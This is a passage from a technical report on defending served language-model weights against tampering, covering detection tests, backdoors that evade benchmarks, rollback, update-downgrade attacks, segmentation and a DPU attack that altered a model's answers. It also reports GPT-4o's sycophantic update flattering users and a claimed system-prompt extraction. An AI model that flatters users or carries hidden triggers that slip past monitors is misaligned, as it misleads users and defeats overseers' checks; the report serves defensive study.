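| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted copy | About 10 answers per prompt | Median detection rate of 77.4% |
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log-probabilities | 10 tokens before and 10 after | AUC of 0.915 |
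| B3IT | Text answers only | 15 tokens | AUC of 0.90 overall, 0.87 for one step of fine-tuning |
| ESF | The original model, to prepare prompts | 5 prompts | At least 99.2% detected |
| RESF | The original model, to prepare prompts | 5 prompts | Up to 98.8% accuracy |

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be ranked reliably. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of only 0.670 on the same altered models used to test log-probability tracking.

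### Missed changes and false alarms

A simplified version of B3IT shows why the threshold matters. The tester sends each of five tied prompts to the model three times. If the model is unchanged and both tokens are equally likely, a prompt gives the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. Suppose that tampering has an 80% chance of breaking each tie, and that a prompt whose tie is broken always gives the same token. The tester could raise an alarm when three, four or all five prompts give the same token all three times.

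| Constant answers needed for an alarm | False alarms per check | False alarms per year, checking hourly | Changes missed per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 10.4% | 907 | 2.7% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 1.6% | 137 | 16.5% |
| All 5 | 0.1% | 9 | 55.6% |

Repeating this check helps, unlike repeating LM-Fix's fixed test, because the answers to an unbroken tie vary between checks. If tampering broke four of five ties, the strictest rule would raise an alarm in a quarter of checks, so hourly checks would take about four hours on average to detect the change. A strict threshold may therefore delay detection without preventing it.

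Testers have chosen cautious thresholds. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities from 189 services for more than four months, and reported a change only if the difference exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. They still found 37 suspected changes, but none of the providers they contacted confirmed one. B3IT detected eight changes in 53 services over 23 days, and a provider's public changelog confirmed that one of them was a switch to a different model.

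Such alarms will therefore often come from ordinary updates or new hardware. A customer can't tell these from tampering without the provider's help, but an operator can respond to an alarm by hashing the weights on the server that triggered it.

### Why a backdoor can pass

Ordinary benchmarks are a weaker check than any of these tests. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a backdoored face-recognition model that lost only 2.35% of its accuracy on average. Comparing total scores also misses changes that cancel out, such as when a model newly fails five questions and newly passes five others. *SVIP* (2024) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the correct model.

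Even an honestly run benchmark is unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities. Without the trigger, the altered neurons may contribute nothing to the answer, just as a weight has no effect when its input is zero. If the tampered model's outputs are therefore identical to the original's, no threshold can separate them.

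Many backdoors slightly change ordinary answers, so sensitive prompts may detect them. Bai and colleagues include backdoors among the changes that ESF detects. Lazarus also shifted the model's predictions on text without the trigger, but by very little. The tests of log-probability tracking and B3IT used models changed by fine-tuning, pruning or random noise, with no deliberate backdoors, so their good scores don't show that either method would detect Lazarus.

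### Rechecking real answers

A tester with a trusted copy can avoid guessing the trigger by rechecking answers that users actually received. In Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, the server and the tester share the random seed that determines how tokens are picked. The server adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the highest total:

zᵢ + T · gᵢ

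The tester feeds the question and the finished answer through the trusted copy, adds the same noise and works out which token the model should have picked at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again because the trusted copy can process all the tokens at once.

Suppose the trusted copy gives totals of 5.31 for token A, 5.30 for B and 3.20 for C. If the server picked B, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it picked C, the gap is 2.11, which is much harder to explain. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, so the method averages the gaps over many tokens.

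Token-DiFR detected compression to 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Subtler changes to numerical precision took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Most of these comparisons used a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Hardware differences made the smallest changes harder to detect. When the researchers accepted results from both A100 and H200 GPUs as legitimate for one Qwen model, the standard test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that chose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Both changes became detectable again when the tester used the same hardware and software as the server, which is usually easier for an operator to arrange than for a customer.

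For backdoors, rechecking has a clear advantage over test prompts. If a trigger makes the altered model write a command that the clean model would almost never write, the gap should be large. The operator should look for individual large gaps as well as averages, since an average over thousands of tokens could hide a short command. The operator also has to recheck an answer in which the backdoor fired. Rechecking a random 1% of answers gives a 1% chance of catching a backdoor that fires once, and about a 95% chance if it fires 300 times. Karvonen and colleagues tested configuration changes and simulated bugs, so it is still unknown how well rechecking works against real backdoors.

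Another version, Activation-DiFR, has the server send a compressed record of the model's internal values. It needed two tokens to detect that a model had been compressed to 4 bits, but the provider has to change its software. *TOPLOC* (2025) takes a similar approach. These records show that the model's calculations match the text, but not that the model chose the text, so a server could substitute different text and then calculate a valid record for it.

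Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted copy, but they have been far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 100-token answer would take about three days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to attach to each API answer a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. It would allow a small share of the computation to fall outside the permitted rounding error, but that share would have to be tiny to rule out an edit the size of Lazarus.

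### How long can a fault go unnoticed?

In September 2025, Anthropic described three infrastructure bugs that had degraded answers from its Claude models. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the problems went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. The causes included routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, describe another bug that prevented the server from choosing the likeliest tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in answers, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

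These bugs were accidents that nobody was trying to hide. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged could plausibly go undetected for much longer. Checking the stored weights would probably not have revealed the bugs either, because they were in the systems around the model.

The 16% figure also shows a difficulty for customers, who usually can't choose which server answers them. If an attacker altered one server in a hundred and the service assigned requests at random, a check of 15 requests would reach that server only 14% of the time. Even then, most of the answers would come from intact servers, and averaging the results could hide the change. The operator can avoid this by sending the full set of test prompts to each server.

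## How does a service return to a verified version, and can it do so within hours?

Suppose an hourly check shows that the weights on a server no longer match their reference. If only a few bits have changed, in-place repair may be enough. Otherwise the operator has to return the service to a verified version, in roughly these steps:

1. Stop sending requests to the suspect servers, but leave them switched on.
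2. Preserve the altered weights, the logs and the records of recent sessions.
3. Find every other server and derived model that the tampering could have reached.
4. Choose the version to restore, and verify it on a machine outside the attacker's reach.
5. Load it on a few servers and test it there.
6. Extend it to the rest of the fleet in stages.
7. Confirm that no server still runs the withdrawn weights.

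Suspect servers should stay on for investigators because switching them off would erase any change made only in accelerator memory. If an attack reached a thousand servers, keeping them all would shut down the service, but the operator could set aside perhaps ten and restore the rest.

To find out how far the tampering spread, staff need to know which files each server runs. Zentera's *How to Respond to a Compromised Open-Weight Model* recommends a registry that records every file by its hash, which identifies that particular file, because a model's name identifies only a family. The registry would also list each file's compressed versions, adapters and retrained descendants, and the agents that use each one.

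Verification needs a separate root of trust, because an attacker who broke into the registry may have changed its list of approved hashes too. The operator can keep the approved list and the public keys on another machine, with different administrators and credentials, and hash the replacement weights there. If the attacker changed only the copies in memory, the operator can reload the version the servers were meant to be running. If the stored checkpoint is also bad, the operator has to use a backup or an earlier version, which is harder to choose if nobody knows when the tampering began.

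Backups are safest on write-once storage, which prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. An attacker with a stolen administrator account then can't overwrite the version the operator needs. A company guide, Sysart's *Automated Model Rollback Strategies for On-Premises AI Production Systems*, recommends keeping at least the last three validated versions. If the operator releases a version every two weeks, three versions cover about six weeks, far less than the nine-month delay in Banerjee and Aarne's invented case. Keeping a full year of these releases would take only 26 terabytes for a 1-terabyte model. Write-once storage also preserves bad checkpoints, so the operator has to verify each file before archiving it.

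At the end of a rollback, the operator can't rely on each server to report its own hash. If a key service controls which servers receive traffic, the operator can remove the withdrawn file's hash from the approved list, and any server still running that file loses its traffic when its key expires. If the attacker changed the weights only in memory, the operator instead has to confirm that every affected server has reloaded its weights, or hash the weights in memory.

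### Files and sessions that depend on the weights

Weights work properly only with the tokenizer they were trained with. A tokenizer gives each token a number, and number 500 might mean "cat" in one release and "tax" in another, so a model restored with the wrong tokenizer would read scrambled text. Sysart therefore recommends storing the tokenizer's configuration, any adapters and the versions of the programs that prepare the input alongside the weights. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model, also belongs in the set. A signature that covers the whole set lets the operator restore it as a unit.

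Compiled code needs more caution. Before a model answers its first request, many servers compile it into instructions for their GPUs and save the result for the next start. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, found that reusing these files saves 27 of the 74 seconds it takes to start a 7-billion-parameter model. If an attacker has controlled the server, the saved files may contain the attacker's code, so compiling the model again is worth the extra half-minute.

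Kim and colleagues propose sharing such files and the weights through a pool of memory that every server in a cluster can read. In their tests on six small models, this cut start-up from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. It would also speed up a rollback, but a single altered entry in the pool would reach every server that read it, so the operator should sign the entries and have each server check the signatures.

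After tampering, the operator should end conversations in progress or move them to the restored version, because otherwise users would keep talking to the attacker's model. For a faulty release, it makes sense to follow Sysart's advice, which is to leave these conversations on the current version and send only new ones to the restored version, so that the model's behaviour doesn't change halfway through.

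When a session moves to the restored model, the server must also discard its KV cache, the intermediate results it saves to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token. The altered weights produced those results, so the restored model has to recompute them from the conversation's text. That text may contain instructions that the altered model wrote for the attacker, so an agent that can run commands should start a new session with new credentials.

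The operator also has to clear any stored answers that the service reuses, and recheck work that the altered model did before anyone discovered the change. Zentera recommends recording the model's hash with each output, so that staff can find the affected outputs and start with those that influenced important decisions.

### Delivering a terabyte to a thousand servers

Suppose 1,000 servers each need a 1-terabyte checkpoint, and the store can supply 200 GB per second in total:

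1,000 × 1,000 GB ÷ 200 GB/s = 5,000 s ≈ 83 minutes

Copying between servers shortens this, because each server that has the checkpoint becomes another source. If every server can send and receive 12.5 GB per second, the speed of a 100-gigabit network connection, one copy takes 80 seconds. In the first 80 seconds, the store supplies 16 servers at full speed. In the next 80 seconds, those 16 supply another 16 and the store supplies 16 more, making 48. The total then rises to 112, 240, 496 and 1,008, so every server has a copy after six 80-second rounds, or 8 minutes.

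A chain can be faster still, because each server passes on the data as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole file. If the store sends the file in 1 GB pieces to 16 chains of up to 63 servers, each link adds 0.08 seconds and the last server finishes after about 85 seconds. This assumes the network can carry all the traffic at once and no server is slow, since a slow one delays every server behind it.

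In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements in a rack of closely connected GPUs. When eight servers copied a model from the same source, each received about 104 GB per second per GPU, compared with 825 GB per second for a single copy. In a chain, all eight received DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose checkpoint is 805 GB, in about 0.32 seconds. That excludes the time to read the model from storage, because it was already in the first server's GPU memory. Few fleets have such fast connections throughout, but the advantage of a chain doesn't depend on them.

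Copying weights from another server's memory also copies any tampering. Each server should check every piece against a signed hash tree before passing it on, so one compromised server can't spread altered weights down the chain. FlashBoot rearranges the weights for fast loading, so its copies would need their own reference hashes.

Developers have also built fast transfer tools for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that repeatedly changes a model's weights while servers use it to generate answers. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that one tool cut the transfer time for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, from 53 seconds to 7.2. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, reports 7.53 seconds for the same model on 48 servers with eight GPUs each. The documentation for another tool, *Checkpoint-engine*, gives about 20 seconds across thousands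 of GPUs.

In the first two cases, the weights come from machines that are training the model, whereas a rollback usually has to start from a stored file. These tools can also replace the weights without restarting the program that runs the model, but a restart is safer after an attack because the attacker may have altered that program too.

Once the file arrives, the server still has to load it. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary loaders took 45–117 seconds to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto four GPUs, although the link to each GPU could have carried its share in about 1.2 seconds. The loaders spent most of that time handling tens of thousands of separate pieces. In Kim and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, loading the weights took 6.9 of the 74 seconds needed for startup, and compiling and other preparation took most of the rest. A terabyte-sized model might therefore need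 several minutes to load and start, plus about 8 minutes for hashing.

### Where the hours go

The table gives a rough time budget for the 1,000 servers. The figures are illustrative, apart from the transfer times calculated above.

| Stage | Prepared operator | Unprepared operator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Up to 1 hour, with hourly hashing | Weeks or months |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 1 day |
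| Containment | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| Transfer | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Hashing and loading | 12 minutes | 1 hour |
| Testing and staged return | 2 hours | 3 days |
| Total after detection | About 3 hours | More than 4 days |

The prepared operator can finish within about four hours of the tampering, and transfer and loading take only 20 minutes of that. For the unprepared operator, they take less than two and a half hours out of several days, not counting the detection delay, so faster copying would hardly help. It might not matter much to the prepared operator either, because the store could send the files to the rest of the fleet while staff tested the first few servers. Even an 83-minute transfer would then fit within the two hours of testing.

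Zentera aims to restrict every affected agent within 15 minutes of the decision to do so, though this is its own benchmark and not an industry standard. It expects testing and rolling out a replacement to take days. That seems reasonable for an unfamiliar model, which has to pass all the tests that the original passed. Because a verified version has already passed them, the operator mainly needs to check that its hash still matches and that it gives the same results as before. Two hours is plausible if those checks are ready to run.

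Detection delay is the largest uncertainty. Nagarajan and Sood, in *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, cite a 2013 Verizon report in which intruders spent an average of more than 34 days in a system before anyone discovered them. The figure is old and covers computer break-ins in general, but it suggests that an efficient rollback achieves little if nobody checks the weights.

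An operator can get better figures from a drill. Sysart recommends deploying a slightly worse model and measuring how long the system takes to detect and replace it. It also suggests corrupting a stored model to confirm that the integrity check rejects it, and stopping a server during a model switch to check whether the process recovers. These drills can measure detection and restoration, but staff who know about a drill may decide faster than they would in a real attack.

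### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The cause was a faulty release rather than tampering, but the case shows how long one very large service took to return to an earlier version.

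OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The company began releasing a model update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and began the rollback on Monday. It says the rollback took this long because it was keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems.

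Detection therefore took about two days from the end of the release, even though the change was visible in ordinary conversations and, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Anthropic's accidental server faults later in 2025 went undetected for weeks, so detection can take longer than two days even when users can see the fault.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because the formal evaluations and user trials looked good. A failed hash check would be easier to act on, since it leaves no doubt that the file has changed.

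The 24-hour rollback suggests that a large operator may spend far longer restoring a model carefully than copying its files. Recovering from tampering could take even longer, because OpenAI had no attacker to remove, no altered weights to preserve and no reason to distrust the previous version. But OpenAI also had less reason to hurry, because the new prompt had already reduced the harm. A new prompt would be a poor stopgap against a backdoor, because the backdoor would still be in the weights.

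The record of what changed should also include the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily confirm this, but it fits the company's account of changing the prompt on Sunday night.

### Automatic action or human approval?

Automation can remove much of the decision time, but it also acts on false alarms. Suppose that one check in a million fails when nobody has tampered with the weights, perhaps because of a reading error. With 10,000 servers checked every hour, the number of false alarms per day is:

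10,000 × 24 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.24

That is about one every four days, or 88 a year. If each one triggered a 20-minute reload of the whole fleet at once, the service would be down for about 29 hours a year. Users would hardly notice if each one removed only the affected server.

Tests based on a model's answers are much less suitable for triggering a rollback. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same schedule would produce 240 false alarms a day. A failed test should therefore prompt only a hash check.

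An attacker might also trigger alarms deliberately. If one failed hash check makes every server reload the weights, an attacker who controls one server can repeatedly interrupt the whole service. An attacker who controls the monitoring system could do the same without changing the weights.

*Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, addresses this problem for a group of firewalls that monitor one another. If an attacker may control up to f of them, the system restores a machine only after at least f + 1 of them accuse it, so at least one accusation comes from an uncompromised machine. If f + 1 machines have definite evidence, restoration begins at once. If some of them only suspect a fault, the accused machine waits for a place in a schedule that limits how many are out of service at the same time. A model operator could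 have several independent machines do the monitoring, and treat a failed hash check as definite evidence and strange answers as suspicion.

Sysart suggests two further limits. After a rollback, the system waits 30 minutes before it can start another. After two rollbacks in a row, it stops automatic rollbacks and calls for a human. These limits prevent the system from switching back and forth when the problem has another cause, such as bad input data. But an attacker could provoke two rollbacks to disable the automation and then alter the weights. The limit should therefore apply only to rollbacks of the whole fleet, and the system should still remove any server that fails its hash check.

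For most services, it makes sense to remove single servers automatically and have a person approve any fleet-wide change. The operator might let software remove up to 2% of the servers, or 200 out of 10,000. If more than that failed the hash check at once, someone would have to work out whether an attacker had reached them or a colleague had entered the wrong reference hash. The other 9,800 servers would meanwhile stay in service, possibly with altered weights. That may be an acceptable risk for a simple chatbot, but if the model can run commands or use credentials, it is probably better to stop it until someone has investigated.

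### Preventing a forced downgrade

As with firmware, an attacker might force a service to return to a genuine but weaker version, such as an old model with a known way around its safety training. Refusing every older version would prevent this but would also prevent a legitimate rollback.

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, avoids this conflict by numbering the signed lists of approved files instead of the files themselves. A server stores the number of the latest list it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower number.

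For example, suppose that list 41 approves model A and list 42 approves the newer model B. An attacker who wants to bring back A could send the servers a copy of list 41. Its signature is genuine, but the servers reject it because they have already received list 42. If the operator wants to bring back A, it signs list 43, which approves A again, and the servers accept it because its number is higher. The attacker can't create a new list like this without the signing key.

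Version numbers alone don't stop a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps sending the servers the list they already have so they never receive a newer one. TUF gives every list an expiry date and adds a small timestamp file, which an automated process re-signs at short intervals. An expired timestamp signals to the servers that something is wrong. Another signed file, the snapshot, records the current version number of each list, so an attacker can't combine lists from different dates.

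An attacker who steals the timestamp and snapshot keys can make servers reject the operator's genuine lists. In what The Update Framework (TUF) calls a fast-forward attack, the attacker signs records that give the latest list's number as, say, 1,000,000. When the operator regains control and issues list 44, the servers reject it as a downgrade. To recover, the holders of the root keys replace the stolen keys. Servers that learn of the replacement delete their stored timestamp and snapshot, and numbering can resume from the genuine lists. This works only if the attacker can't also steal the root keys, so TUF keeps them offline and can require signatures from several of them to make a change.

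The servers also have to apply the rules correctly. Enginsight's *CVE-2022-29173* describes how go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, didn't properly compare new lists with those it had already accepted, so an attacker could make it install older software. An operator can test for this in a drill by sending the servers an old list. The stored numbers need protection too, because an attacker who controls a server could reset them. A hardware counter that only counts upwards would make this harder.

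TUF can't guarantee that a rollback will succeed because, according to its specification, an attacker who controls a server's connection can always block updates. An attacker can also take the signing service offline. The timestamp then eventually expires, and the servers will reject any new list, even one that approves the right version, so the operator needs a protected second way to sign a timestamp.

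### Restoring clean copies on a schedule

An operator can also restore servers regularly without waiting for an alarm. Castro and Liskov designed such a method in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* because a compromised server may appear to work normally.

One recovery system, tested on a group of four file servers, uses a hardware timer to interrupt each server periodically and hand control to a small program in read-only memory, which a remote attacker can't alter. The program restarts the server, which then uses a hash tree to find any data that is wrong or out of date and fetches correct copies from the other servers. A separate security chip helps set up new keys, so an attacker who stole the old ones can't keep impersonating the server.

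The servers take turns recovering, so the service keeps running. In a test with about 200 MB of data, recovery took 43 seconds and slowed the work by 16%. With 1 GB, it took 144 seconds and slowed the work by 2%. Faster restarts could cut an attacker's window for compromising a second server to 1.5 minutes, but would slow the work by 27%. The researchers simulated the special hardware and the restarts, so a real system might perform differently.

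The design also has every server process each request, and users accept an answer only if enough servers agree. A language model would need much more computing power to run this way, and intact copies sometimes give different answers to the same question. Comparing answers also wouldn't help if all the servers had loaded the same altered checkpoint, and Castro and Liskov acknowledge that copies are of little use if they are likely to fail together. The regular restarts are easier to adopt. Castro and Liskov suggest keeping a reference copy of the data on a disk that is normally write-protected, which suits weights well because they don't change in service.

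Self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT) restores servers on a schedule, without voting. It runs a service on several virtual servers, takes each one offline after a fixed time and reloads it from a clean image while the others do its work. In Nagarajan and Sood's example, five servers are online while three are being cleaned. Their test system exposed each server for four hours and took 44 seconds to replace it. Bangalore and Sood (2009), in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, report that SCIT had little effect on a web application's response time.

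Model servers take longer to reload. If each of the 1,000 servers is out of service for 20 minutes, the cost depends on how often the operator restores them:

| Interval between restorations | Capacity lost | Servers out at any time | Longest a change in memory can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8.3% | About 83 | 4 hours |
| 1 day | 1.4% | About 14 | 1 day |
| 1 week | 0.2% | About 2 | 1 week |

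The schedule also needs room for emergencies. Sousa and colleagues calculate the shortest interval as:

T = ⌈n/k⌉ · (⌈f/k⌉ + 1) · D

n is the number of servers, k is how many can be out of service at once, f is the number of compromised servers to allow for, and D is the time each restoration takes. The brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 servers, 50 out of service at once and 20 minutes per restoration, a full cycle without emergency slots would take 6 hours 40 minutes. Leaving time after each group to restore up to 50 compromised servers doubles this to 13 hours 20 minutes.

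Restoring a service doesn't close the route the attacker used. In one of Nagarajan and Sood's examples, replacing a web server during an attack delayed the attacker by only the 166 seconds needed to find the new server and start again. An attacker with an automated attack could return in under three minutes and keep control for most of the next four hours. Frequent replacement hinders an attacker more if they need many hours to get in or can't repeat the attack.

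Hourly hashing can detect altered weights with much less overhead than reloading them every few hours. Scheduled restoration is more useful when an attacker may have compromised the hashing program or altered software that the hash doesn't cover. A daily or weekly restart from a clean image could address both problems with little overhead. The operator should still hash the weights in memory before each restart, preferably from another machine, because reloading erases evidence of tampering. The operator should also check the stored image, because if an attacker had altered it, the scheduled restarts would install the altered version on every server.

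## What does network segmentation around accelerator clusters add?

Restoring a server achieves little if the attacker can get back in within minutes or has already reached the recovery copy. Segmentation addresses both problems by limiting which machines can connect to each other.

Company networks traditionally had a strong outer firewall and few barriers behind it, so an attacker who got through could move around freely. Zero trust is a response to this weakness. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207), tell designers to assume that an attacker is already on the network. Under their scheme, a request goes through these steps:

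1. A program on one machine asks for something on another, such as a stored checkpoint.
2. An enforcement point in front of the store holds the request and passes it to a decision point.
3. The decision point compares the request with the operator's policy. It takes into account which program and machine sent the request, and whether the machine's software is approved and up to date.
4. If the policy allows the request, the enforcement point opens a connection with only the access that the task needs. Otherwise it refuses.

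The NIST document refers to a decision for each request in its definition, but its detailed rules let one decision cover a whole session. Revoking a stolen credential may therefore leave the attacker's existing connections open. The decision point can end a session early, and the operator should make sure it does so during containment.

Rose and colleagues call the area behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible. They compare it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and is trusted equally.

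### Which zone may write to which?

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, divide an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone receives outside requests, and the others are for computing, data storage and management. Protecting weights requires finer divisions, because training and inference (running the finished model) share the computing zone. An operator might use these six:

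| Zone | What it may write to in other zones |
|---|---|
| Training | A holding area in the model store, for new checkpoints |
| Signing | The model store's list of approved manifests |
| Model store | Nothing |
| Inference | Nothing |
| Server management | Software and settings on training and inference servers |
| Recovery copy | The model store, but only during a rollback that two people have approved |

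Inference servers can read only approved checkpoints. A program inside the recovery zone fetches each newly approved checkpoint and saves it to write-once storage, so no other zone needs permission to write there. Every zone can also send entries to a separate log server, which doesn't allow changes to existing entries.

Suppose an attacker takes over a program on an inference server and steals the credential it uses to fetch models. If they try to overwrite a checkpoint in the model store, the enforcement point blocks the write because the credential is read-only. The credential also won't work from another machine if the decision point requires proof of a key held in the original server's hardware. The attacker can't even reach a login page in the signing or recovery zone, because the network permits no route there from the inference zone.

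The refused write is also a useful alarm. An inference server never has a legitimate reason to write to the model store, so even one attempt is worth investigating.

The attacker can still copy the checkpoint that the server is allowed to read and alter the weights in that server's memory, so the operator still needs to hash the weights in memory. A more powerful credential would let the attacker reach further. The Hugging Face attacker, for example, collected several credentials, and zones would have slowed that attack only if each credential gave access to just one zone.

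Server management is the weak point in the table's rules. Staff can restart a server and reinstall its software through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for remote administration. If one management network covers every zone, an attacker who controls it can change the model store and the recovery copy despite the other rules. Signing, the model store and the recovery copy therefore need their own management network, with different administrators.

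### Why accelerator clusters are harder to police

When data arrives over an ordinary network, the receiving server's operating system passes it to the right program, and security software on the server can inspect it along the way. Accelerator clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead. A program opens a region of its memory to the network card, and another machine can then read or write that region without involving the receiving server's operating system. Security software on that server may therefore not detect the transfer.

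Operators use RDMA because it is fast. Guo and Tomlinson describe training runs in which tens of thousands of accelerators exchange data in short, intense bursts. A server with eight accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit connection, can carry 3,200 gigabits per second. If one processor core could inspect 10 gigabits per second, inspecting all of that traffic would take 320 cores, more than such a server usually has.

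NIST's guidance for high-performance computing, Special Publication 800-234, makes allowances for this. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May 2026. It adapts 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue of security measures, starting from the baseline for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025), sets out the adapted controls in detail:

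- Access to one zone should not automatically give access to another.
- Only administrators may log in to the storage and management zones. Users can reach stored data through an API.
- Administrators should reach the management zone by an approved route, separate from the one that users take.
- Where inspection would slow a large data flow, the operator can inspect a copy and leave the original to continue unimpeded.
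- Where encrypting internal traffic is impractical, the operator can use private networks that outside machines can't reach.

Inspecting a copy can reveal an attack but can't stop it in time. The Lazarus edit changes only about 172 KB of weights in a 16-bit format, which a 400-gigabit connection can deliver in about 3.5 microseconds.

The draft also relaxes identity checks inside the system. Users need multi-factor authentication to enter, but connections between machines inside don't need it. Operators often don't make users log in again after a set time, because an interruption could ruin a long job. This makes the computing zone a large implicit trust zone, which Rose and colleagues want to avoid.

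A training run may need one shared network, because all its accelerators have to exchange data constantly. Inference is easier to divide because many copies of the model work independently. Suppose an operator splits 1,000 inference servers into 20 groups of 50, with separate credentials and no traffic between groups. An attacker who took over one server could then reach 49 others instead of 999, and staff could isolate the whole group while keeping 95% of the service running. Each group only has to be large enough to run any model that spans several servers.

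The route from the model store to inference is also a sensible place for the strictest checks. A server that loads a 1-terabyte checkpoint once a week might use that route for only about 80 seconds a week, so thorough checks would add little overhead.

Two parts of the draft need adjusting for model weights. The draft gives logging in the storage and computing zones the lowest priority, because logs from thousands of machines can overwhelm the system. But writes to the approved part of a model store are rare, perhaps one every two weeks, so the operator can record all of them in detail. The draft also warns that backing up all the data may be impractical, and puts configuration files and critical project data first. Approved checkpoints belong in that priority group, but most intermediate training data doesn't.

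### Putting the enforcement point on a DPU

An attacker who controls a server can switch off a firewall running on it. A DPU, a separate computer on the server's network card, has its own processor and operating system, so it can keep filtering the server's traffic after an attacker takes over the host. It can also handle encryption, which frees the host's processor for other work.

In NIST's terms, the DPU is an enforcement point directly in front of one server. The decision point runs elsewhere and sends the DPU rules over a separate control network. The operator has to prevent the host from changing the DPU's settings, or an attacker on the host could remove the rules.

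A DPU can filter only the traffic that passes through it. Accelerators in the same rack may exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips, and clusters may use other network cards for the fast network between racks. The operator needs to check which routes the DPU covers before treating a server as isolated.

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced a platform that extends hardware enforcement to AI agents. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* describes its two main parts. OpenShell confines each agent to the files, networks and tools that the operator has listed. Sentry, which is not Gan and Ghodsi's hashing system of the same name, monitors agents from hardware and can quarantine one that breaks the rules. Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that more than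 100 companies were using the platform at launch. NVIDIA's claim that the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face attack is untested. The platform controls what agents do, but an agent with altered weights might still do plenty of harm with the access it legitimately has.

### When the enforcement point is the target

A DPU can often read and write its host's memory directly, so an attacker who controls the DPU may be able to both bypass the network rules and change the model. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated this on an NVIDIA platform. CNN reported, in a story carried by Scripps News, that the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home rather than go to hospital. The attack took less than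 a minute, and users had no sign that anything had changed.

The attacker generally needs access to a network that can reach a DPU or BMC, and the operator must have disabled certain security settings. NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing in these "hypothetical scenarios" that the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

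Two outside hardware experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attack fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. That is consistent with NVIDIA's reply, since a long-known method can still reach a valuable new target. An IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is an obvious protection to check. The isolated virtual machines described earlier should also help if the operator hasn't given the DPU access to the machines' memory.

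CNN's account gives two examples but no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but tells us little about how reliable it is. The more important unknown is how many real clusters have the necessary settings disabled.

Some evidence suggests that operators neglect basic settings. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes scans by the security company Lava between March and May 2026. Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose GPU monitoring service was open to the internet without a login. These servers listed over 12,000 GPUs in total and belonged to nearly 300 organisations.

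That service reports data about the GPUs, not their weights, so its exposure doesn't show that anyone could have changed a model. But about a quarter of the servers also exposed a debugging feature that an outsider could use to crash the monitor. The operator would then lose its reports of memory errors, which might be an early sign of Rowhammer. Lava found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified software, which suggests that the exposure wasn't the operators' mistake. A rule that allowed only the operator's own monitoring server to connect would still have kept outsiders from reaching the feature.

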